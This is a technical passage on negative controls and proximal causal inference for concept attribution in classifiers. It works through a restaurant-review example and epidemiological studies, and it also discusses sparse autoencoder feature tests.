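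Rahman and colleagues then built better test cases by matching images that differed in the target concept but had similar labels for the other six concepts. The image-editing method found the right concept in all 16 resulting classifiers, and TCAV found it in 11. But matching balances only labeled concepts. When a second model relabeled the same pairs, some of the other concepts differed by as much as 0.90 standard deviations. In the restaurant data, matching reviews on noise complaints would likewise balance food praise only to the extent that noise complaints predict it.

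*Phantom Evidence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a good negative control matches everything that drives the result except the thing under test. It lists shuffled labels as one way to build such a control. But shuffled labels don't meet this standard under confounding, because shuffling breaks the link to food praise as well as to service praise.

### When every null feature fails and many real ones do too

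*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how much one can infer about a feature's role in a network from a passed null test. The experiment uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers called features, most of which are zero for any given input. Researchers usually name a feature after whatever tends to be present when it is active.

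The study trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The "concept" for each feature was the next token (a word or part of a word) that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active. A feature passed the enrichment test if that token was more than four times as common as usual. For each of the four layers, the test also had to judge four null features:

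- a random direction in the activations;
- the direction of a real feature with its coordinates shuffled;
- the same direction with noise added;
- a feature that was almost never active.

All 16 null features failed, with enrichment of at most 1.2. According to the study's own appendix, this set "tests little". The noisy copies were meant to resemble real features, but their enrichment was 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the originals.

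The study then tested the 150 most enriched features in each layer by ablating them, which means subtracting a feature's contribution from the model's activations. If a feature contributes specifically to predicting its token, the model's predictions should get worse mainly where that token comes next. The study counted a feature as supported when the extra damage at those positions exceeded 1.96 standard errors. For comparison, it also ablated other features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different tokens.

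Of the 600 enriched features, 405 had enough examples and a suitable match. Ablation supported 45% of these (95% confidence interval 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the enriched features tested lacked support from ablation.

Some of these failures may be due to the ablation test. The study checked the test on directions that should affect the chosen token, and in the larger model many of them had the wrong effect. The check worked in the smaller model, where ablation detected 90% of the directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. Adding a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the 405 features, and 30% had no support from either intervention. The study also changed several parts of its analysis after seeing the first results, although the original analysis gave a similar figure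 of 46%, compared with 7% for controls.

The matched features are better controls than random directions because they show that removing an equally active feature does not usually have the same effect. But the matching doesn't account for concepts that occur together. A feature for food praise could be as active as one for service praise, or much more active, and matching on activity would not show whether one had been mistaken for the other. Ablation also measures the effect of editing an activation, which can differ from the effect of adding a concept to the text.

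A knockoff is a more sophisticated null feature, an artificial copy of a real feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, made knockoffs for the 512 most active of 32,768 features in the language model Pythia-70M. A classifier then used the features and their knockoffs to predict the sentiment of movie reviews. Features that mattered much more than their own knockoffs counted as discoveries. The method selected 129 features, with a threshold designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

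Knockoffs preserve correlations, so they can help separate a service feature from a food feature when both are in the analysis. If the food feature is missing, the service feature can pass because it is correlated with food praise, which predicts sentiment. The guarantee also assumes a good model of how the features are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximates them with a normal distribution, although most sparse features are usually zero. The target was the review's sentiment label rather than the network's output, so a discovery shows that a feature is informative about the label but not that the network uses it.

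### Why one control does not give the corrected effect

Dividing the main estimate by the association with a negative control removes the bias only if the bias is the same size in both. In the influenza study, the risk ratio was 0.56 during the season and 0.39 before it. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.44, which would imply that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. It is more likely that the bias was larger before the season than during it.

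Subtraction also fails for the restaurant reviews. The raw effect is 0.40 and the difference in W is 0.42, so the "corrected" effect would be −0.02. Both numbers depend on the gap in food praise, δ = 0.6, but to different degrees. Food praise raises the probability that W = 1 by 0.7, so the difference in W is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. It raises the score by 0.5, so the bias in the raw effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

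Adjusting for W as if it were a measured covariate removes only some of the bias, because reviews with the same W can still differ in food praise. Comparing scores separately among reviews with W = 1 and W = 0, then averaging over the population, gives an effect of 0.28. If the tick box itself were the confounder, 0.28 would be the right answer, and the average scores for every combination of A and W would be the same as they are here. The analyst therefore can't tell the two situations apart from those averages.

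With stronger assumptions, one control can sometimes be enough. Tchetgen Tchetgen's control outcome calibration approach (2014) uses the score each review would have received without service praise as a stand-in for the confounder. It assumes that this score accounts for the whole association between A and W, and its simplest version also assumes that service praise has the same effect on every review. To estimate that effect, the analyst regresses W on A and Y, divides the coefficient on A by the coefficient on Y, and reverses the sign.

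If every review scored exactly the average for its combination of food and service praise, the regression would give −0.08 − 0.14A + 1.4Y, and the estimated effect would be 0.14/1.4 = 0.10, which is correct. Real scores also vary with the wording. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is unrelated to A, U and W, the estimate falls to 0.025. With slightly more variation, it becomes negative. Penning de Vries and Groenwold likewise find that random error in the outcome biases this method, though it would not bias an ordinary linear regression.

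To convert the difference in W into the bias, the analyst needs to know the ratio of food praise's effect on the score to its effect on W. Here that ratio is 0.5/0.7, and multiplying it by the difference of 0.42 gives the correct bias of 0.30. Under further assumptions, a second proxy on the treatment side lets the analyst estimate the ratio without food labels.

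## How two proxies can stand in for an unlabeled concept

The analyst can use the tick box W to detect confounding in the restaurant reviews, but removing that confounding also requires the ratio of food praise's effect on the score to its effect on W. In *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects*, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018) show that even in a simple linear model with normally distributed variables, an analyst can't work out the sign of A's effect from A, Y and W alone. If the ratio is also known, the analyst can get the effect by subtraction.

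A second proxy can supply the ratio. Suppose some reviews include a photo of a dish, and let Z equal 1 for those reviews. Diners who praise the food attach a photo 80% of the time, and other diners do so 30% of the time. Among reviews that praise the service, those with a photo praise the food more often, so their scores are higher and their boxes are ticked more often. If the photo has no other link to the score or the box, both gaps come from the difference in how often the reviews praise the food. Dividing the gap in scores by the gap in ticks cancels that difference and leaves the ratio.

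### The assumptions

Z is the treatment-side proxy and W is the outcome-side proxy. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (Cui, Pu and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual assumptions, which appear below slightly adapted. Y(a) is the score a review would get if someone set its service praise to a, and ⟂ means "is independent of".

1. Consistency: Y = Y(a) whenever A = a. A review that already praises the service has the score it would get if someone set A to 1.
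2. No confounding beyond U and X: Y(a) ⟂ A given U and X. Among reviews with the same food praise and the same measured covariates, service praise is as good as random.
3. Overlap: 0 < P(A = 1 | U, X) < 1.
4. Independence of Z: Y ⟂ Z given A, U and X. Once we know what a review praises, the photo carries no further information about the score.
5. Independence of W: W ⟂ (A, Z) given U and X. Among diners who say the same about the food, the tick box is unrelated to both service praise and photos.
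6. Existence of a bridge: some function h satisfies E[h(W, a, X) | U, X] = E[Y | A = a, U, X] for each a. This outcome bridge function turns W into a quantity that responds to U exactly as the score does, on average.
7. Statistical completeness: if a function g satisfies E[g(U) | Z = z, A = a, X = x] = 0 at every z, then g(U) is zero. In other words, Z varies enough with U to reveal any difference that depends on U.

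These conditions allow Z to influence A and W to influence Y. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) explain in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* that a variable that influences neither A nor Y, such as the photo or the tick box, can serve as either proxy. They also point out that analysts often already have suitable proxies among the covariates they would otherwise adjust for directly.

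Assumptions 2, 4 and 5 involve U, so the observed data can't confirm them. As with negative controls, subject knowledge can support parts of them. A neural network's design can also help, since a classifier that reads only the text cannot respond to a photo. But diners who attach photos may also write in a way that raises the score, which would violate assumption 4, and having some diners who use every feature of the review site would violate assumption 5. If Z is invalid, the identification result no longer holds, as *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) stresses.

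The analyst can check overlap at each value of X, but not at each value of U. Completeness and the existence of a bridge also concern U, and Cui and colleagues note that completeness is not directly testable. But if the analyst assumes how many values U has, a condition on the observed proxies can replace both.

### The matrix formula

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, derived the basic result for discrete variables. Suppose U, W and Z have k values each, and leave out X, since the same steps work within each of its levels. Let P(W|U) be the k × k matrix whose columns give the distribution of W at each value of U, and define P(W|Z,a) and P(U|Z,a) in the same way among reviews with A = a. Let P(y|Z,a) be the row of probabilities that the output equals y at each value of Z. The two independence assumptions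 give

P(W|Z,a) = P(W|U) P(U|Z,a) and

P(y|Z,a) = P(y|U,a) P(U|Z,a).

The unknown matrix P(U|Z,a) appears in both equations, so we can eliminate it. If P(W|Z,a) is invertible, then P(W|U) is too, and the equation for W gives P(U|Z,a) = P(W|U)⁻¹ P(W|Z,a). Substituting this into the equation for y and rearranging gives

P(y|U,a) = P(y|Z,a) P(W|Z,a)⁻¹ P(W|U).

The last step is to average over food praise in the whole population, by multiplying both sides by the column P(U). The left side becomes P(y | do(A = a)), by the ordinary adjustment formula. On the right, P(W|U) P(U) is simply P(W), the distribution of W among all reviews. Therefore

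P(y | do(A = a)) = P(y|Z,a) P(W|Z,a)⁻¹ P(W).

An analyst can compute the right-hand side without food labels. For a numerical score, a row of averages E[Y|Z,a] replaces P(y|Z,a).

The matrix P(W|U) contains the proxy's error rates, such as how often diners who don't praise the food tick the box anyway. These rates are usually unknown, but the formula doesn't require them because they enter only through the product P(W|U) P(U), which is observable. The formula does require P(W|Z,a) to be invertible, which the analyst can check in the data. With two-valued proxies, this means W and Z are associated within each level of A. When U has no more values than the proxies, invertibility guarantees both completeness and a bridge.

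An earlier method, by Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl (2014), does need the error rates. As Miao and colleagues describe it, the method works out P(W|U) from the data and then uses it to correct for U. This requires W to be independent of Y given U, and a further matrix, P(y,W|Z,a), to be invertible. In the reviews, the independence assumption would fail if diners who tick the box also tend to write more warmly about everything. Miao and colleagues' formula would still work, as long as this warmth is unrelated to service praise and photos among diners who say the same about the food.

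*Controlling for Latent Confounding with Triple Proxies* (Deaner, 2022) compares the two-proxy approach with one that uses three measurements, all independent of one another given the confounder. The outcome itself can be the third measurement. The three-measurement approach requires stronger independence assumptions but identifies some quantities that the two-proxy approach can't.

### The running example, step by step

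With the photo added, 1,000 reviews divide as follows. The analyst sees every column except the one for food praise.

| Service praised? | Photo? | Reviews | Share praising the food (hidden) | Share with W = 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 350 | 0.914 | 0.840 | 0.757 |
| Yes | No | 150 | 0.533 | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.400 |
| No | No | 300 | 0.067 | 0.247 | 0.233 |

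The top row is calculated from the 500 reviews that praise the service, 400 of which also praise the food. Photos accompany 80% of the 400 (320 reviews) and 30% of the other 100 (30 reviews). Of those 350 reviews with photos, the share that praises the food is 320/350 = 0.914. The share with W = 1 is therefore 0.914 × 0.9 + 0.086 × 0.2 = 0.840, and the average score is 0.914 × 0.8 + 0.086 × 0.3 = 0.757.

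The analyst first checks that the two proxies are associated within each level of A. The share with W = 1 differs by 0.840 − 0.573 = 0.267 among reviews with service praise and by 0.480 − 0.247 = 0.233 among the others, so the matrix is invertible in both groups.

The next step is to find the bridge. With two-valued proxies, it is the solution of two linear equations for each value of A, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) sets out. Writing h(w, 1) = b + cw, the equations for reviews with service praise are

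0.757 = b + 0.840c and 0.567 = b + 0.573c.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.190 = 0.267c, so c = 0.714 and b = 0.757 − 0.714 × 0.840 = 0.157. For reviews without service praise, c = 0.167/0.233 = 0.714 again, and b = 0.400 − 0.714 × 0.480 = 0.057. The slope c is the missing ratio, 0.5/0.7.

Finally, the analyst averages the bridge over W in the whole population. Since W equals 1 in 76% of reviews with service praise and 34% of the others, it equals 1 in 55% of all reviews. This gives

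E[Y | do(A = 1)] = 0.157 + 0.714 × 0.55 = 0.55,

E[Y | do(A = 0)] = 0.057 + 0.714 × 0.55 = 0.45.

The estimated effect is 0.10, which is correct. Averaging over W separately within each level of A would only have reproduced the raw scores of 0.70 and 0.30.

Using the same proxies as ordinary covariates doesn't work nearly as well. Among reviews with W = 1, the average score is 0.774 with service praise and 0.465 without, a difference of 0.309. Among reviews with W = 0, the averages are 0.467 and 0.215, a difference of 0.252. Weighting these differences by 0.55 and 0.45 gives 0.28. The same calculation with other covariates gives the rest of this table:

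| Method | Estimated effect of service praise |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.40 |
| Adjusting for Z as if it were food praise | 0.35 |
| Adjusting for W as if it were food praise | 0.28 |
| Adjusting for Z and W together | 0.25 |
| Two-proxy formula | 0.10 |

The example also shows why the error rates don't matter. Suppose diners who praise the food tick the box 95% of the time and the others 10%, instead of 90% and 20%. The table of observed shares and scores could be the same, but it would now mean that 53% of reviews praise the food and that food praise raises the score by 0.61 instead of 0.5. The analyst can't tell from the table which error rates are right, but doesn't need to, because the slope of the bridge is 0.714 and the effect of service praise is 0.10 in both cases.

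Miao and colleagues rewrite the two-valued formula as a weighted average of the scores with and without a photo. The weights add up to 1, but they can be negative. For reviews with service praise, they are −0.0875 with a photo and 1.0875 without. Half of all reviews praise the food, but among reviews with service praise, 53% do even when there is no photo, so the formula has to extrapolate slightly beyond the groups in the data. For reviews without service praise, it extrapolates further, with weights of 1.3 and −0.3. Extrapolation magnifies sampling error, so weakly informative proxies can make the estimate very unstable even when every assumption holds.

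### Two-stage regression

In linear models, the same idea becomes a pair of ordinary regressions. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues start from

E[Y | A, Z, X, U] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂U + β₃X,

E[W | A, Z, X, U] = η₀ + η₁U + η₂X.

The independence assumptions show up as absences: Z is missing from the equation for Y, and both A and Z are missing from the equation for W. Averaging both equations over U, given A, Z and X, replaces U with its expected value. Using the equation for W to eliminate that expected value gives

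E[Y | A, Z, X] = constant + β₁A + (β₂/η₁) E[W | A, Z, X] + (β₃ − β₂η₂/η₁)X.

The analyst first regresses W on A, Z and X and keeps the predictions, Ŵ. The analyst then regresses Y on A, Ŵ and X, and the coefficient on A estimates the causal effect β₁. Standard software for instrumental variables can run both regressions at once, with W as the endogenous variable, Z as the instrument and A as a covariate. It also corrects the standard errors for the uncertainty in Ŵ.

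For the reviews, the first regression gives Ŵ = 0.240 + 0.345A + 0.249Z, and the second gives 0.057 + 0.10A + 0.714Ŵ. If the scores also varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two-stage estimate from a sample of 1,000 reviews would have a standard error of about 0.035. Its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.03 to 0.17, which is wide but excludes zero. The raw difference has a smaller standard error, about 0.014, but it is centered on 0.40 rather than 0.10.

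Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues also use the coefficient on Ŵ to test for confounding. Unlike the difference in W, this coefficient would be zero if the classifier ignored food praise. A non-zero coefficient does not by itself show bias, because a hidden concept such as praise for the view could affect the score but be unrelated to service praise. Bias also requires W to differ by service praise.

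### Continuous proxies

Many proxies have more than a few possible values, and U may be a matter of degree. The matrix equation then becomes an integral equation for the bridge:

E[Y | Z = z, A = a, X = x] = ∫ h(w, a, x) f(w | z, a, x) dw, for every z,

where f is the probability density of W. The analyst can estimate everything in this equation except h, and looks for an h that makes it hold. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) describes a bridge of this kind as recovering the effect of Z on Y from the effect of Z on W. In the reviews, that is exactly what the slope of 0.714 did.

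The effect then follows from

E[Y | do(A = a)] = E[h(W, a, X)],

where the average on the right runs over the whole population. The proof uses the assumptions one after another. Because Z is unrelated to Y once A, U and X are fixed, the left side of the integral equation is an average, over U, of E[Y | A = a, U, X]. Because W is unrelated to A and Z once U and X are fixed, the right side is an average of E[h(W, a, X) | U, X] over the same distribution of U. The difference between these two functions of U therefore averages to zero at every value of Z, and completeness implies that the difference itself is zero. So the h that solves the observable equation also satisfies the definition of a bridge, which involves U. Averaging over U and X in the population gives the formula, provided there is overlap and no further confounding.

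If W recorded food praise perfectly, h would be the average score at each value of W, A and X, and the formula would reduce to ordinary adjustment.

With an imperfect proxy, the integral equation can be hard to solve. Averaging over W smooths out the details of h, so very different functions can produce almost the same left-hand side. A small sampling error in the average scores can then cause a large error in h. Statisticians call such problems ill-posed and usually handle them by restricting how complicated h can be. The two-stage method applies a strict restriction by assuming a linear bridge, which can cause error if the true bridge is curved.

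### Why several bridges can give one effect

When W has more values than U, many different functions can be bridges. Suppose the review site replaces the tick box with the question "Would you recommend a dish?" and the answers "no", "maybe" and "yes". Diners who praise the food choose them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the others 60%, 30% and 10%. For A = 1, the bridge must average 0.8 among reviews that praise the food and 0.3 among the rest. Here are two functions that do:

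| | No | Maybe | Yes | Average if U = 1 | Average if U = 0 | Average over all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bridge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Another bridge | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The difference between any two bridges averages to zero at every value of U, so it also averages to zero over all reviews. Both functions take values below 0 or above 1, which no score could have, but only their averages matter.

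Having several bridges still complicates the statistics, because an estimate of h might not converge to any one of them as the sample grows. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) noted that almost all earlier methods for calculating standard errors in proximal inference had assumed a unique bridge. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls*, avoid that assumption wherever they can. They show that an estimate of the effect can converge to the right value even if the estimate of the bridge does not converge.

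### The treatment bridge and the doubly robust estimator

An analyst with food labels could also remove the confounding by giving each review that praises the service a weight of 1/P(A = 1 | U), which is 1.25 if it praises the food and 5 if it doesn't. Cui and colleagues found a way to do the same without the labels. Their treatment bridge q is a function of Z, A and X that solves

E[q(Z, a, X) | W, A = a, X] = 1/P(A = a | W, X).

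The average outcome is then

E[Y | do(A = a)] = E[1{A = a} q(Z, a, X) Y],

where 1{A = a} equals 1 for reviews with A = a and 0 for all others. Here W and Z have swapped jobs, so the completeness condition now applies to W.

For reviews that praise the service, the solution is q = −0.25 with a photo and q = 7.25 without one. These weights average to the right values. Among reviews that also praise the food, 80% have a photo, so the average weight is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 7.25 = 1.25. Among the rest, 30% have a photo, so the average is 0.3 × (−0.25) + 0.7 × 7.25 = 5. Applying the weights to the scores in the table gives 0.35 × (−0.25) × 0.757 + 0.15 × 7.25 × 0.567 = 0.55. For reviews that don't praise the service, the weights are 6.5 with a photo and −1 without one, and the result is 0.45.

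Since q does not depend on the outcome, an analyst can reuse it for other questions. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) uses one q to estimate how often the outcome would fall below each threshold. For the reviews, these estimates could show whether service praise shifts every score a little or a few scores a lot.

Cui and colleagues' doubly robust estimator combines the two bridges:

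E[Y | do(A = a)] = E[h(W, a, X)] + E[1{A = a} q(Z, a, X) (Y − h(W, a, X))].

The doubly robust formula gives the right answer if either h or q is correct, and the analyst doesn't need to know which. Suppose an analyst mistakenly uses the average score at each combination of A and W as h. The part of the formula that contains only h then gives an effect of 0.28, as before. But with the correct q, the weighted errors contribute −0.18, which brings the total to the correct value of 0.10. If h is correct and q is wrong, the errors Y − h average to zero in every group defined by A and Z, so they still average to zero under any weights based on A and Z. If both h and q are wrong, the formula can give a wrong answer. It can also do so if one of the proxies is invalid, because both bridges depend on the same independence assumptions. When U is recorded and serves as both Z and W, the formula becomes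 the standard doubly robust estimator, which also combines an outcome model with weights.

Kallus and colleagues show that having both bridges can also make completeness unnecessary. They assume that a true outcome bridge exists and that some q solves the observable equation above. Then every h that solves the integral equation gives the same average as q, so it gives the right effect even if it isn't a true bridge. Completeness requires a proxy to reflect every possible variation in U, while this condition concerns only the variation that matters for A and Y. The condition is still an assumption about the unobserved concept, and Kallus and colleagues prove that solving both observable equations is not enough.

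### Fitting the bridges with kernels and neural networks

Flexible methods let the analyst estimate h or q without choosing a formula in advance. Kallus and colleagues train h against a second function, the critic. The critic weights the errors Y − h(W, A, X) according to Z, A and X to push their average as far from zero as possible, while training adjusts h to bring the average back toward zero. If no critic can move the average away from zero, h solves the bridge equation. Both h and the critic can be neural networks or can come from a kernel method, which builds a smooth function from similarities between data points. The same approach works for q.

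*Density Ratio-Free Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning* (Bozkurt, Zenati and colleagues, 2025) uses kernels to fit both bridges for treatments that can take many values, such as a dose. The paper explains that having both is useful because the better choice depends on which proxy is more informative, which an analyst seldom knows. In earlier experiments, methods based on h did better when Z was more informative, and methods based on q did better when W was.

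*Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the fixed kernels with neural networks that learn which features of the data to use. Its bound on the error of the combined estimate depends on the smaller of the errors in the two bridges. The method beat its competitors in most of the settings tested, which included treatments in the form of images. The method could matter for concept attribution if the proxies or the concept were lists of activations instead of yes-or-no labels.

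In *PROXIMALFM*, Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) replace the bridge equations with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They train it on many artificial datasets whose true effects are known. Given a new dataset with the columns marked as X, Z, W, A and Y, the model estimates the effect and its uncertainty in a single pass. It outperformed other methods by the widest margin when the confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. But Muller and colleagues built the artificial data to satisfy the independence assumptions, so the model will treat an invalid proxy as valid. They also could not guarantee completeness even in their own simulations, so they gave the proxies more dimensions than the confounder instead.

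### A test of no effect

Sometimes the proxies are too coarse to identify the effect but can still help to show whether there is one. Miao and colleagues' test starts from the hypothesis that A has no effect on Y at any level of U. In that case, P(y|U,a) is the same for every a, and the matrix equations give

P(y|Z,a) = P(y|U) P(W|U)⁻¹ P(W|Z,a).

The product P(y|U) P(W|U)⁻¹ does not depend on a, so the same coefficients must link the outputs to W in all the groups defined by A and Z. For the reviews, the four average scores, plotted against the four shares with W = 1, should therefore fall on one straight line. Instead, the two groups with service praise lie on a line 0.10 above the line through the other two.

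In a finite sample, the points would never line up exactly, so the test fits the common line, giving more weight to the more precise averages, and compares the remaining errors with a chi-squared distribution. If A, Z and W have i, j and k values, that distribution has ij − k degrees of freedom, and the test needs at least one. In the reviews, each variable has two values, which gives 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom.

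The test requires less than identification does. Suppose food praise had three levels (none, mild and strong). A photo has only two values, so it couldn't satisfy completeness, and in general the analyst couldn't recover the size of the effect. If the three-way question replaced the tick box, the test would still have 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 degree of freedom, as long as the distributions of W varied enough across the four groups. If food praise had only two levels, the analyst might not need Z, because CEBaB's service labels have three values and the tick box alone could be enough.

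A rejection supports the claim that the network responds to service praise only if the independence assumptions hold, since an invalid proxy can also push the points off the line. A failure to reject doesn't rule out an effect, because the sample may be too small or the effect may happen to keep the points in line. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding*, study the second possibility for continuous variables when W is the only proxy. For example, if the averages of Y and W both change in a straight line with A, some multiple of W will always match the average of Y, however large the effect of A. Their test therefore compares whole distributions instead of averages, but they found that it can still miss a real effect when Y and W are strongly related. They add a treatment-side proxy to detect the effect in those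 cases.

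## Epidemiological studies that corrected for an unmeasured confounder

The two-proxy formula gave the right answer for the restaurant reviews because the numbers in that example satisfied every assumption. Epidemiologists have applied the same method to real data, where nobody knows the true effect and they have to justify each assumption. Much of their justification relies on facts about time, the body and medical instruments, only some of which have an equivalent in a neural network.

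### Severity of illness and right heart catheterization

A right heart catheter is a thin tube that doctors thread through a vein into the heart to measure pressure and blood flow. Comparing critically ill patients who get one with those who don't can be misleading, because doctors may use it on the patients they worry about most. Medical records don't fully capture how ill someone is, so severity of illness is the suspected confounder.

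In their 2020 introduction to the method, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues reanalyzed data from SUPPORT, a large study of seriously ill patients. Doctors had catheterized 2,184 patients within their first 24 hours of intensive care and treated 3,551 without a catheter. The outcome was the number of days a patient survived, capped at 30.

The data included ten measurements from a blood test during the same 24 hours, each a noisy reading of a condition that changes by the hour. Four that were strongly correlated with both catheterization and survival became the proxies. Z consisted of the blood's carbon dioxide level and a measure of how well the lungs were supplying it with oxygen. W consisted of the blood's pH (its acidity) and its hematocrit (the share of its volume that is red cells). X consisted of the other covariates.

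Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues had no medical reason for this split and considered each of the four measurements equally likely to be valid in W or Z, so they used an algorithm that ranked the measurements by their association with treatment and with survival. It assigned the strongest predictor of survival to W and the strongest predictor of treatment to Z, then repeated this with the rest.

An ordinary regression estimated that catheterization shortened survival by 1.25 days (standard error 0.28, 95% confidence interval about 0.70 to 1.80). The two-stage proximal regression estimated 1.80 days (standard error 0.43, 95% confidence interval about 0.96 to 2.64). The evidence for unmeasured confounding was borderline, because the coefficient on predicted pH, which should be zero without such confounding, was 1.9 standard errors from zero.

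The correction made the estimated harm larger, which is a reason for caution. If doctors catheterize sicker patients, the ordinary regression should overstate the harm, and a correction should shrink it. The larger estimate could still be right. The ordinary regression had already adjusted for many signs of severity, and the remaining confounding might bias the estimate in the opposite direction, for instance if doctors withheld the catheter from patients they thought were beyond help. But this explanation comes after the result, and Bots and colleagues advise analysts to state the expected direction of a bias in advance.

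The proxies are also open to doubt. The method requires Z and W to be related only through the confounder and the covariates, but carbon dioxide, which is in Z, directly affects blood acidity, which is in W. Doctors act on these results, so a poor oxygen reading could lead to other treatments that affect survival, which would invalidate Z. The analysis also assumes that the blood test came before the catheter, although both fell within the same 24 hours.

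In concept attribution, an unlabeled concept plays the role of severity, and an analyst can observe it only through several imperfect proxies. Proxies for food praise might include the word "delicious", the number of dishes a diner mentions and a long description of dessert. The requirement that the proxies be informative carries over well, because the analyst can check whether they are associated with one another among reviews with the same service label.

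The medical justification for assuming that Z is independent of the output doesn't carry over to a text classifier. A laboratory error in an oxygen reading has no direct effect on the patient's body. But if a diner calls a cocktail "delicious", the word is a misleading signal of food praise that the classifier still reads, and it may raise the score. A signal taken from the text can therefore serve as W, which is allowed to influence the output, provided that service praise doesn't affect the signal. It can't serve as Z if the network responds to it directly. An algorithm that sorts signals by the strength of their associations, as in the SUPPORT reanalysis, would not detect whether the network responds to a signal directly.

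### Air pollution and the order of events

Time order is a much better basis for choosing proxies. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen asked whether fine particles in the air (PM2.5) increase the number of deaths on the same day. An unmeasured confounder could be anything that varies daily and affects both PM2.5 and deaths, such as weather conditions that the recorded temperature doesn't capture.

The analysis used the next day's pollution as Z and the previous day's deaths as W, since the future can't affect the past. It adjusted for temperature, ozone, the previous day's pollution, the season and long-term trends. The main dataset covered 2,621 days in Philadelphia between 1999 and 2006. The table gives the estimated change in the square root of daily deaths for each additional unit of PM2.5, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

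| City | Standard regression | Two-proxy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 0.0084 (0.0048 to 0.0120) | 0.0045 (−0.0006 to 0.0097) |
| New York | 0.0037 (0.0001 to 0.0072) | −0.0008 (−0.0043 to 0.0028) |
| Boston | 0.0001 (−0.0037 to 0.0039) | −0.0026 (−0.0071 to 0.0019) |

On a day with 120 deaths in Philadelphia, the standard estimate implies about 1.8 more deaths for a 10-unit rise in PM2.5, and the corrected estimate implies about 1.0. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe the corrected effect as significant, but its confidence interval includes both zero (p = 0.085) and the standard estimate of 0.0084. The correction alone therefore does not rule out that pollution had no immediate effect, or that the standard regression was right.

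A separate test gave stronger evidence of confounding. In Philadelphia, deaths on a given day were associated with pollution both one day later (p = 0.017) and two days later (p = 0.007), which could not have caused them.

The same test indicates how informative the proxies are, because the correction depends on the association between Z and W. The ratio of the coefficient linking them to its standard error was 2.7 in Philadelphia, 1.5 in New York, and close to zero in Boston. A common rule of thumb for two-stage regression is that this ratio should exceed three. The corrected estimates for New York and Boston are therefore weak evidence, and their confidence intervals may be too narrow.

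Time order also doesn't rule out every link between yesterday's deaths and tomorrow's pollution. The method assumes that today's value of the confounder accounts for any such link, but a heat wave that builds over a week could link them in ways that a single day's value doesn't capture. Measurement error, the subject of *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, is another problem. If today's pollution reading is imprecise, tomorrow's reading may contain extra information about what people breathed today. Z would then be associated with deaths through the effect of pollution itself. Errors in concept labels cause the same problem. If annotators miss some praise for the service, a proxy related to the missed praise will predict the score even among reviews with the same service label and the same food praise.

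Other researchers have used the design over longer periods and for hospital admissions. *Long-Term Exposure to Air Pollution Below Regulatory Standards and Cardiovascular Diseases* studies Medicare enrollees in areas with low pollution. Z is pollution in the year after the admissions under study, and W is the number of admissions for the same cause in the year before the exposure.

*Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US* combines negative controls with a case-crossover design. It compares pollution on the day a person died with pollution on the same weekday in other weeks of that month. Because each person is compared only with themselves, age, smoking history and other stable traits cancel out, and the negative controls are needed only for confounders that change over a few weeks. An analyst of restaurant reviews could compare several reviews by the same diner, which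 would remove confounding by the diner's permanent habits but not by the quality of a particular evening.

### When the outcome can influence later treatment

Unlike deaths in a study of air pollution, many outcomes affect later exposure. In *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1 Mobile Device Data*, Cui, Fowler and colleagues (2026) studied whether texting a close contact improved same-day mood for one participant in a smartphone study of people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. An earlier analysis had found a benefit during one 81-day period, but sleep, medication and therapy sessions could have affected both texting and mood.

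The outcome was a daily score for negative mood, from 0 (best) to 32 (worst). In the main proximal analysis, Z was texting two days later and W was mood two days earlier, so the researchers didn't need any new variables. A simple regression estimated that texting lowered the score by 3.90 points (95% confidence interval 2.31 to 5.48). The proximal analysis estimated that texting raised the score by 0.24 points, with an interval from a 3.39-point decrease to a 3.86-point increase.

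The benefit therefore disappeared, but the new interval is too wide to rule out a smaller benefit. Regressions that also adjusted for the previous one or two days gave decreases of 1.46 and 2.03 points, both within the new interval.

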